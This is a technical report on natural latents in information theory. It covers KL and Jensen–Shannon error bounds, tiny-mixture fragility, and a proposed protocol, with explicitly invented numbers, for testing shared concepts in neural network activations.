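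Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof before they found a fatal flaw in the resampling step. The proof replaced the latent with a constant most of the time, which made the relevant distributions look almost identical, and then kept only the second-order terms of the divergence. That approximation is good only when the ratio of an outcome's probabilities under the two distributions being compared is near 1. Replacing the latent this way shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

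The claim was false as well as unproved. With Lorell's help, Harwood and Gillen found cases where resampling increases the error by an arbitrarily large factor. Here is a simple example constructed for this report. Suppose X1 and X2 are both 1 with probability 10c, X1 is 1 and X2 is 0 with probability c, and both are 0 otherwise, where c is small. Let Λ = X2. Its only nonzero error is H(X2|X1), which is about 4.8c bits.

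Redrawing Λ from X1 makes the error larger. When X1 is 1 and X2 is 0, the new latent is usually 1, a value that almost never occurs with X2 = 0. Each such case adds a penalty of about log₂(1/c) bits, so the new error is roughly 0.9c log₂(1/c) bits. That is 4 times the original error when c is one in a million and nearly 8 times when c is one in a trillion, and the factor keeps growing as c shrinks. Redrawing from X2 would not increase the error here, but it would if we added the same rare cases with X1 and X2 swapped.

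Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, repaired the step by changing the measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares two distributions U and V with their average M:

JS(U||V) = ½ D(U||M) + ½ D(V||M)

If a fair coin chooses between U and V, and one sample is then drawn from the chosen distribution, JS is the information that the sample carries about the coin. It can't exceed 1 bit, because a fair coin carries only 1 bit. Each outcome adds at most the average of its probabilities under U and V, so the rare case above adds at most c, however surprising it is.

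The square root of JS also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the two ends of a chain of distributions is at most the sum of the distances between neighbors. Lorell used this to show that, after resampling from X1, one redundancy error is zero and the other is at most (2√ε1 + √ε2)², where ε1 and ε2 are the original redundancy errors. The mediation error has the same bound, with ε_med in place of ε2. All three errors are therefore at most 5(ε1 + ε2 + ε_med). If each error starts at 0.01 bits, the tighter bound is 0.09 bits and the simpler one is 0.15 bits. This result covers only resampling and doesn't yield a deterministic latent, because nobody has published the merging step for JS errors.

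Harwood and Gillen looked for counterexamples to the overall result and found none. For two-valued observables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For three-valued observables, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79, although their optimizer often got stuck.

In August 2026 Lorell published a proof that a computer had checked line by line in the language Lean, after about a month of directing language models. For any X1 and X2 with finitely many values, and any latent Λ, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

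I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) ]

with C = 1771. Another researcher, who had written a formal statement of the conjecture independently, confirmed that the proof covers that version. Contributors brought the constant down to 698 and then to 96. One of them extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on the number. The constant can't go below 1.948, a limit already above the worst ratio that Harwood and Gillen had found. Lorell expects the true value to lie somewhere between 2 and 5.

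### What the constant costs

The table gives the guaranteed total error of the deterministic latent for two measured stochastic totals.

| Constant | Stochastic total of 0.05 bits | Stochastic total of 0.001 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1771 | 88.6 | 1.8 |
| 698 | 34.9 | 0.70 |
| 96 | 4.8 | 0.10 |
| 2, if the true constant is that low | 0.10 | 0.002 |

A guarantee of 4.8 bits can be useful, but only when the best trivial latent has a larger error than that. For two strings with 20 shared bits and 20 private bits each, the best trivial latent has an error of 20 bits, so 4.8 bits is a large improvement. For two places that share a single yes-or-no label and otherwise vary independently, that error is only 1 bit, and the measured stochastic total would have to be below about 0.01 bits for the theorem to guarantee anything better.

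The factor of 96 is much larger than needed in a Gaussian example. For the two noisy copies of a signal at σ = 0.1, the formula of Sula and Gastpar gives a lowest possible stochastic total of 0.62 bits. Multiplying by 96 gives 59 bits, far more than the constant latent's error of 2.83 bits. Rounding X1 to intervals of width 0.5 gives a deterministic latent with a mediation error of about 0.51 bits and a redundancy error of about 0.73 bits. Their total of 1.24 bits is twice the stochastic total, so a factor near 2 would roughly fit this case.

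Every latent over a strongly correlated Gaussian pair has at least one error of about 0.2 bits or more, a limit that *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) also derives. A latent over a Gaussian pair can therefore have a stochastic total of 0.05 bits only if the pair shares 0.05 bits or less, and then the constant latent already achieves it. Totals that small are good evidence of structure only when the shared variable is discrete or nearly discrete.

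The restriction to finite observables is mild because the constant doesn't depend on how many values they can take. The theorem therefore applies to binned activations at any bin width and to activations stored at ordinary computer precision. For continuous Gaussian observables, *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) claims a similar result, that the deterministic error is at most a constant times the stochastic error, but leaves the proof for a later post.

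A more awkward restriction is that the theorem bounds the sum of the errors. A counterexample found by the language model Claude Opus 5 shows that we can't always keep the mediation error fixed and let only the redundancy error grow. Let X1 be a fair coin flip and X2 a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, so they share 0.531 bits. Let the latent reveal X1 1% of the time and stay blank otherwise. It has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a total redundancy error of 0.0047 bits.

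A deterministic latent with no more mediation error than this can't be constant, because the constant latent's mediation error is 0.531 bits. But any nonconstant function of the two flips has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as much. Revealing X1 less often increases this factor without limit. However, the constant latent exceeds the target mediation error by only 0.005 bits, which makes little difference to the sum of the errors.

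The conversion theorem also doesn't identify Γ, which is why Lorell would like a constructive proof. In practice, a researcher would look for Γ by clustering or rounding and then measure its deterministic errors. If they are small, the central theorem applies to Γ directly and the value of C no longer matters. The conversion theorem is more useful for deciding whether Γ is worth searching for.

### Tiny mixtures

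These guarantees all assume that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the distribution of the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows what can happen if they agree only approximately.

Let X1 and X2 be the input and output of a channel, each a string of a million bits. If the channel works, X2 equals X1 and the natural latent is the whole string. If it is broken, X1 and X2 are independent and the natural latent is a constant. Alice assigns a probability of 1/2⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

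The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would turn Alice's opinion into Bob's. This is small compared with the million bits in each string. The string is a natural latent for Alice and the constant is a natural latent for Bob, each with an error of about 2⁻³⁰ bits. Yet the string carries a million bits about the observables and the constant carries none. Longer strings and smaller mixing weights make both errors as small as desired, while the difference in information between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence.

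*Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) treats this as essentially the same fragility as in exact common information, which a little noise can reduce to zero.

Alice and Bob could settle their disagreement by using the channel once, but someone testing a network may face events too rare to appear in the data. In an example derived for this report, the channel transmits a million-bit string on one occasion in a million and is broken otherwise, so the observables share about 1 bit on average. A sample of 50,000 pairs has a 95% chance of containing no working transmission, in which case it looks just like a sample from a channel that never works. The constant latent has a mediation error of 1 bit if the channel occasionally works and 0 if it never does, and longer strings would make the first error arbitrarily large.

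Samples can only show that the true distribution is close to some hypothesis, and this closeness doesn't bound the error. Milder versions of this problem must be common in text. Suppose paragraphs carry 500 bits each and one document in a thousand repeats its opening paragraph word for word. The repeats alone add about half a bit to the information two paragraphs share, and a sample of a thousand documents has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

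A small change in belief can overturn a latent. One commenter on the tiny mixtures post did not think this was a defect, because a short scientific paper can rightly change how its readers divide up the world. The commenter also suggested that a sensible agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis instead of forming one for the mixture.

That suggestion works in Wentworth's example. We can construct a latent that equals X1 if the two strings match and is blank if they don't. It is natural for Alice, who expects it to be the whole string, and for Bob, who expects it to be blank. If the channel had an even chance of working, someone who saw only X1 couldn't tell whether the latent was blank, so the redundancy error would be 1 bit. That is the largest error at any mixing weight, and the latent carries half a million bits at an even chance. The million-bit gap therefore comes from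 giving each agent the simplest latent for their own distribution.

Wentworth's post reaches a similar conclusion through a different kind of resampling. The latent is a copy of X1 redrawn given X2, together with a copy of X2 redrawn given X1. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* argues that this latent is never much worse than the best one, so a poor score is also evidence that no good latent exists. When Alice and Bob each build this latent from their own distribution, the two latents still differ by about a million bits in what they usually reveal, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any value of the latent implies about the strings. An addendum proves a general bound of this kind, which Wentworth calls mediocre because it grows with the number of observables.

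### Latents that survive a change of mixture

Wentworth and Lorell partly answer this by requiring the latent to stay natural as the proportions of a mixture change. Suppose the data come from several sources, such as news, fiction and computer code, and we compute Λ by the same rule for all of them. If the errors are small for every set of proportions, they are small for each source alone, because a mixture can consist entirely of one source.

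Redundancy doesn't require this check. A predictor trained on one source does at least as well on that source as a predictor trained on everything, so the average of the sources' redundancy errors can't exceed the mixture's error. A source that makes up a tenth of the data therefore has at most ten times the mixture's error. For example, a certificate of 0.14 bits for the whole dataset guarantees an error of at most 1.4 bits for that source.

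The guarantee is weaker for mediation, because a small error on a mixture of sources doesn't ensure a small error within each source. Wentworth and Lorell argue that it's enough for the error to have zero gradient, meaning that slight changes in the mixture's proportions leave it unchanged to first order. A counterexample constructed here refutes this claim if the gradient has to be zero only at the current proportions. Let X1 and X2 be fair coin flips that always match in one source and always differ in the other. In an equal mixture they are independent, so the constant latent has no mediation error. The gradient is also zero, since the error is at its minimum. Within each source, however, the error is one bit.

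It is safer to measure the mediation error on each source separately. This protects against mixtures of sources that the researcher has thought of and sampled, but not against the one-in-a-million channel.

### Which divergence to measure

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of a ratio that has no upper limit. In the channel that works one time in a million, the whole 1 bit of mediation error comes from an event that 50,000 samples will probably not contain. The JS mediation error, which compares the true distribution with the one that would hold under exact mediation, is half a millionth of a bit, so missing the event makes little difference to a test that uses this measure.

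JS errors can still be underestimated. A classifier trained to distinguish real samples from factored ones gives a lower bound on JS, equal to 1 bit minus its log loss, so a poor classifier makes a latent look better than it is. Samples can also miss fine structure, even though JS can't exceed 1 bit. The distribution made of 10¹² isolated pairs has a JS mediation error of nearly 1 bit, but 50,000 samples can't reveal it. Certifying a small JS error between continuous activations therefore also requires known noise or some other assumption.

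An upper bound on a KL error is also an upper bound on the JS error, since JS(P||Q) is at most half of D(P||Q). The converse is false, so JS errors can't support the central theorem in its usual form. If the strings have a billion bits and the channel works one time in a million, the constant latent has the same negligible JS error. The latent that equals X1 when the strings match is almost perfectly redundant and has about 1000 bits of entropy, but the constant latent contains no information about it.

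JS errors do support a guarantee about accuracy, derived here. Suppose Alice computes a label from X1 and a colleague computes it from X2, and they disagree with probability a. Suppose also that Bob's latent has a JS mediation error of m bits. If mediation were exact, the two labels would be independent given Bob's latent, and independent labels can agree often only if each is nearly certain. A JS error of m changes the probability of any event by at most 1.18√m. So Bob can guess Alice's label correctly with a probability of at least

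1 − a − 1.18√m

With 1% disagreement and a JS error of 0.0001 bits, the formula guarantees 97.8% accuracy. In the billion-bit example, Bob would guess "blank" and be right 999,999 times in a million, and the formula guarantees nothing beyond that accuracy.

The triangle inequality also limits how much a tiny mixture can change the JS errors. Suppose the same rule computes the latent under two distributions of the observables, and the JS divergence between those distributions is d. Comparing the two distributions and their factored versions shows that the square root of each JS error differs between them by at most 4√d, a bound again derived for this report. If a latent has no error under one distribution and d is 0.0001 bits, its error under the other is at most 0.0016 bits. For KL errors, Wentworth and Lorell prove a comparable result only when the latent satisfies its conditions exactly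 under one of the distributions. The error under the other distribution is then at most the divergence D from that distribution to the one where the conditions hold exactly.

| Claim | KL errors | JS errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A mediator determines a redundant variable to within a few bits | Proved | False |
| A mediator predicts a redundant variable with high accuracy | Proved | Derived above |
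| Resampling from one observable roughly preserves all three conditions | False | Proved, with a factor of 5 |
| A stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one | Proved for finite observables, with a constant of 96 | Open |
| A fixed latent's errors stay small under a nearby distribution | Only if the conditions held exactly | Derived above |

Whether to use KL or JS errors depends on what the translation is for. If a rare mistake could add many bits, as when Bob has to transmit Alice's latent exactly, KL errors are necessary. If Bob only has to name Alice's label correctly nearly every time, JS errors are enough, and they are insensitive to the rare events that a finite sample can't measure anyway.

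## A complete test on a trained network, and what has been tried

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic measurement of both errors on the activations of a trained network. The closest work is a few informal experiments by Wentworth and some research on features that images and text share.

### Wentworth's experiments

Wentworth first tried to match features across networks using a simple MNIST digit classifier. A few misclassified or barely correct images dominated every effect, and the phenomenon he was looking for hardly mattered.

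Wentworth then switched to a small image generator, which turns a vector of input numbers into a picture. Its Jacobian lists how much each pixel changes when each input number changes slightly, and a singular value decomposition finds the input directions with the largest effects. When two separately trained generators produced nearly the same picture, they roughly agreed on the ways that picture could easily change. Distant parts of a picture also depended strongly on the same few input directions but were otherwise sensitive to different things. Both results are roughly what one would expect if natural latents exist, though he described the work as rough and had not derived the predictions carefully.

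A Jacobian measures sensitivity, and converting that sensitivity into bits requires a noise model. Suppose the input varies randomly along one direction, and this moves one feature in each of two patches by 10 times the noise scale. The patches are then two noisy copies of one signal, with noise of σ = 0.1 relative to the signal, so they share 2.83 bits. A latent that specifies the variation along that direction lowers the mediation error to zero. Such a figure would hold only near one picture, and Wentworth did not report one.

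In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on a more ambitious project, an image editor that would change natural latents inside a standard image generator to make edits such as moving one person's head. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from the failure because they had taken the quickest route at every step. Wentworth later called the project a major mistake. He thought the results were about as good as those from the small generator, but he had set a much higher standard for this project.

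In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), John Wentworth writes that his main focus has moved on from natural latents. The post proposes training networks with different architectures on images or video and looking for what they all represent, but reports no such measurements.

Dhimoïla and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, come closer to measuring redundancy. They study models that place images and text in one space, and assume that a shared concept has the same average energy (roughly, strength of activation) for both. They found that a small set of features active for both images and text accounted for all of the alignment between the two. Equal energy is a weaker condition than redundancy, because two unrelated features that are each active on 10% of inputs can have the same average energy even though neither helps predict the other.

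### Statistical and mechanistic checks

In the comments on *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a reader asks how to find the natural latents in a model such as Llama. The reply is that a researcher would typically find an internal signal by any method, then check whether it satisfies the two conditions for some choice of observables. The reader then asks whether that check would use samples or the network's mechanism, and is told this is still a big open question.

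The argument for samples is that both errors are properties of a probability distribution, and samples come directly from that distribution. A statistical check also works for any candidate, even if nobody understands how the network computes it. But it misses events too rare to appear in the sample, as with the tiny mixtures.

A mechanistic check could cover those events. Suppose a generator picks a scene type at random, then produces each of two patches using only the scene type and that patch's own random numbers. We can prove from the wiring alone, without any samples, that the patches are independent given the scene type. Real generators usually let every input affect every patch, so a proof would have to bound many small influences instead of pointing to a missing connection.

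For a classifier, knowing the mechanism answers only part of the question, because the weights don't determine which images occur. If two patches of activations depend on separate sets of pixels, the direction rule implies that their mediation error is at most that of the pixels. But the pixels may be strongly dependent, and we can only measure that from data.

Most existing mechanistic methods also test a different kind of mediation. Mueller (2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as work to understand, explain or modify a network's behaviour by studying its internal components. In that field, a component mediates a behaviour if the network's inputs affect the behaviour through it. For example, *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that amplifying eight filters associated with a target class changed an image classifier's answer to that class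 in 76.3% of 270 trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. This is good evidence that the filters influence the answer, but it doesn't bound I(X1;X2|Λ) for any pair of observables.

Interventions also produce artifacts. Activation patching copies one component's activation from one run of a network into another and attributes the change in output to that component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the measured effect also includes interactions with other components. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) traces an apparent scaling law for interventions to the units used to measure them, a problem much like choosing a noise scale.

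For now, samples seem to be a better source for the numbers than analysis of the network's mechanism. Mechanistic analysis is more useful for choosing observables that don't depend on the same pixels, and for finding rare routes between them that would not show up in a sample.

### A protocol for two patches

The protocol below is this report's own proposal, based on the earlier results, and all of its measurements are invented. The candidate latent Λ is the type of scene in a photograph: street, forest, beach or indoor room. The four types are equally common, so Λ carries 2 bits.

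**Before looking at the test data**, the researcher fixes everything that could change the answer:

- The input distribution is a stated collection of photographs. One million of them, each contributing one pair of patches, form the test set. The researcher uses others for all design and training.
- The observables are a convolutional network's activations at two opposite corners, 256 neurons each, in a layer early enough that the two corners depend on separate pixels.
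- Human annotators supply the scene type, using the whole photograph.
- Each neuron receives independent Gaussian noise, small enough that running the network with it lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point.
- A codebook of 16 reference vectors for each patch turns the noisy activations into codes B1 and B2.

The researcher also fixes the decision rule. The test accepts the latent if the upper bounds on all three errors are below half the lower bound for the best trivial latent. It rejects the latent if the lower bound on any error is above half the upper bound for the best trivial latent. Otherwise the result is undecided. The factor of one half is arbitrary, but the researcher must not adjust it afterwards.

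**Bounding the errors** starts with the codes. The log loss of a predictor trained on other photographs gives an upper bound on each redundancy error. Plug-in entropies with the small-alphabet margins give the other bounds. Six quantities each need an upper and a lower bound, so each of the twelve bounds needs about 99.6% confidence for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence.

| Quantity, in bits | Invented estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
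| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundancy error, first patch | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Redundancy error, second patch | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mediation error | 0.05 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Error of the constant latent | 1.88 | 1.77 | 1.99 |
| Error of the copy of B1 | 2.12 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| Error of the copy of B2 | 2.12 | 2.05 | 2.19 |

The best trivial latent has an error of at least 1.77 bits. The test accepts the scene type because all of its errors are below 0.19 bits, which is less than half of that (0.89 bits). By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any exact mediator between the codes leaves at most 0.24 of the label's 2 bits uncertain. The scene type also determines any exactly redundant variable to within 0.19 bits.

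If the same estimates came from 20,000 photographs, the test would be inconclusive, because the upper bound on the mediation error would rise to about 0.80 bits while half the lower bound for the best trivial latent would fall to about 0.65 bits.

**The full noisy activations** must be tested separately, because the codes may omit most of the information the patches share. The Gaussian noise bound can be far too loose to accept anything in this test. If each neuron still varies by 2σ within a scene type and the neurons are uncorrelated, each contributes 1.16 bits, so the bound for 256 neurons is 297 bits.

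Rejection is easier. The constant latent is the only trivial latent with finite errors here, and its error is I(X1;X2). The scene type carries 2 bits, so it can reduce that error by at most 2 bits. If the patches share more than 4 bits, more than half of the error must remain, and the rule rejects the scene type. InfoNCE, run with a critic fixed in advance, gives a lower bound on the shared information. If this bound is 5 bits after allowing for sampling error, the scene type leaves at least 3 bits unexplained.

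The redundancy result still holds despite this rejection. By the direction rule, the clean activations at each corner also determine the scene type to within 0.12 bits, so any exact mediator between the corners' activations must still contain nearly all of the label's information.

### Controls and what each one catches

Planted latents test whether the procedure finds the right answer when that answer is known. The researcher replaces the real codes with artificial ones. Each patch's code gives the correct scene type 99% of the time and also contains private detail, and mistakes are independent between patches. The redundancy errors are 0.097 bits and the mediation error is zero, so the test should accept. In a second planted dataset, both patches' codes also include the result of the same coin toss. This raises the mediation error to 1 bit, and the best trivial latent's error is about 1.2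 bits, so the test should reject. A weak predictor might fail the first check, and an estimator that always returns zero would fail the second. To test the codebook too, the researcher can plant the signals in artificial activation vectors.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* includes a small test with a planted latent, a Gaussian signal with variance 1. The 24 observables are copies of the signal with independent noise of scale 0.5. The calculated mediation error was zero to within rounding, and a single copy carried 2.14 bits less information about the signal than all 24 together. The calculation used the known covariances, so it tested the formulas but not estimation from samples.

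A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. These directions are an obvious source of candidate latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a planted test of this method. They built 100-dimensional vectors, each combining about 20 of 3200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

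Pairing patches from different photographs of the same scene type tests for bias from finite samples, because the true mediation error is then zero. With a million photographs, the plug-in estimate for these shuffled pairs should be about 0.0006 bits if each patch has 16 codes, but it would be 17.9 bits with full-precision activations. Shuffling the labels instead checks the redundancy test. No predictor should then average less than 2 bits of loss, and a lower figure suggests that test photographs leaked into the training data.

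Running the test on an untrained network with the same architecture helps detect structure that comes from the images rather than from training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that language models need this control too. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the explanation to judge which words had activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random weights across layers. When every token received a fresh random embedding, so that the input had no consistent structure, the scores were near chance.

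Some results do show an effect of training. The gap was wider in the smallest model, and earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess-playing models had found clear differences. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the usual scores missed. Features from the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while features from random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few.

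Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem when they used a trained language model but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 at identifying a concept from a few features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on targeted edits.

For the two patches, suppose the untrained network gives a redundancy error of 0.15 bits and the trained one gives 0.10 (again, invented numbers). The scene type is still redundant, and the theorem still applies. But nearly all of the redundancy comes from the photographs, so the result is poor evidence that the network learned the concept. If the untrained network instead gives 1.5 bits, training has made the scene type much easier to read from the codes.

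The choice of random weights affects the results. Heap and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and these gave results closer to the trained model's than the original starting weights did. Scale also matters when the noise is fixed, because a network with small activations loses more information to the same σ. Several random networks are better than one, since a single network could give an unusual result by chance. For the same reason, *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a study of how language models bring a hidden variable into a form they can verbalize, compares its interventions with one control per wrong concept instead of a single random control.

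Applying a random rotation to each patch's activations shows whether the test depends on the choice of axes. If the researcher rotates the codebook too, every code stays the same, whereas binning individual neurons would give a different result.

That difference isn't always a mistake. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers describe its computations about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so a claim about those neurons can reasonably depend on their axes. Caples points out that trained transformers also have a few unusually large dimensions, although theories of the architecture predict that no dimension is special. Such dimensions can dominate a codebook, and rotation would not reveal this because it preserves distances. The researcher should therefore also repeat the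 test after rescaling every dimension to the same variance.

### Whose distribution?

An estimator measures the errors under whatever distribution supplies its samples. A classifier doesn't define a distribution over images, so the tester has to choose a dataset. A generator or language model also defines its own distribution, and a latent can pass the test under that distribution but fail on a dataset, or the reverse.

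Suppose Λ records whether the light at the first patch comes from the left or the right, with both equally common, and each patch clearly shows its own lighting. In real photographs the two patches agree only 90% of the time, because some scenes have several lamps, so knowing the second patch's lighting leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Λ. A generator that has learned to use one light source might make the patches agree 99.9% of the time, which leaves 0.01 bits. The direction of the light would then be nearly redundant across patches in the generated images but not in the photographs.

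The test should use real data if the goal is to learn about the physical world from a network. To learn which variables organise the generator's own pictures, it should use samples from the generator, which can produce as many as the budget permits.

Translation between a person and a network is harder, because the theorem assumes that both have the same distribution over the observables. Wentworth and Lorell require this agreement only for X1 and X2, so the two agents may disagree about everything else. A researcher could therefore look for observables on which the generator's samples closely match real data, then run the test separately on the samples and on the real data. Passing both tests would not prove that the distributions match exactly, but running both would catch the problem in the lamp example.

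### Where to divide the system

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the agents agree on how to split the world into observables. A small example, constructed for this report, shows how much depends on this assumption. A picture is divided into quarters. Both upper quarters show the weather, and both lower quarters show the ground surface. The weather and the surface are independent, and each has eight equally likely values. Each quarter also has 5 private random bits. The candidate latent is the weather and the surface together, which is 6 bits.

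| Quantity, in bits | Left half and right half | Top half and bottom half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mediation error | 0 | 0 |
| Larger redundancy error | 0 | 3 |
| Error of the best trivial latent | 6 | 0 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

Each side of the picture shows both the weather and the surface, so the latent is exactly natural for left and right. The top half shows nothing about the surface and shares no information with the bottom half, so the constant latent is the natural one for top and bottom. The picture and its distribution are the same in both columns.

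The stochastic error also depends on the size of the pieces. In the planted test with 24 noisy copies of a signal, splitting the copies into two groups of 12 lowers the error from 2.14 to 0.49 bits.

The gap between the pieces matters too. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a system that changes step by step, in which one part of the state almost never changes and the rest gradually loses information about its starting value. The lasting part is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and a much later one. Suppose the rest of the state is a fair bit that flips with probability 0.1 at each step. It adds 0.53 bits to the mediation error after one step, but only 0.008 after ten. Neighbouring patches of a photograph probably share texture and edges in a similar way, which is a good reason to test distant ones.

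Adragna raises the problem for collections of objects. All dogs share whatever makes them dogs, but the grey dogs with three legs share something more, and every other group of dogs may have its own natural latent. Ten dogs form 1013 groups of two or more, and the definition doesn't determine which of these latents a network should learn.

Researchers have even more freedom when choosing how to split up the neurons within a layer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses networks that learn to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The expected algorithm appears in these networks only if the researcher first translates the activations into new variables and then groups those variables. An earlier attempt that grouped the original units directly did not find it.

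A researcher can at least report whether the test gives the same result for other reasonable splits. Ten distant patches form 45 pairs, and bounding the mediation error for every pair on the same million photographs raises the margin only from 0.14 to 0.18 bits. A scene type that passes for all 45 pairs is a much better candidate for a shared concept than one that passes for a single pair.
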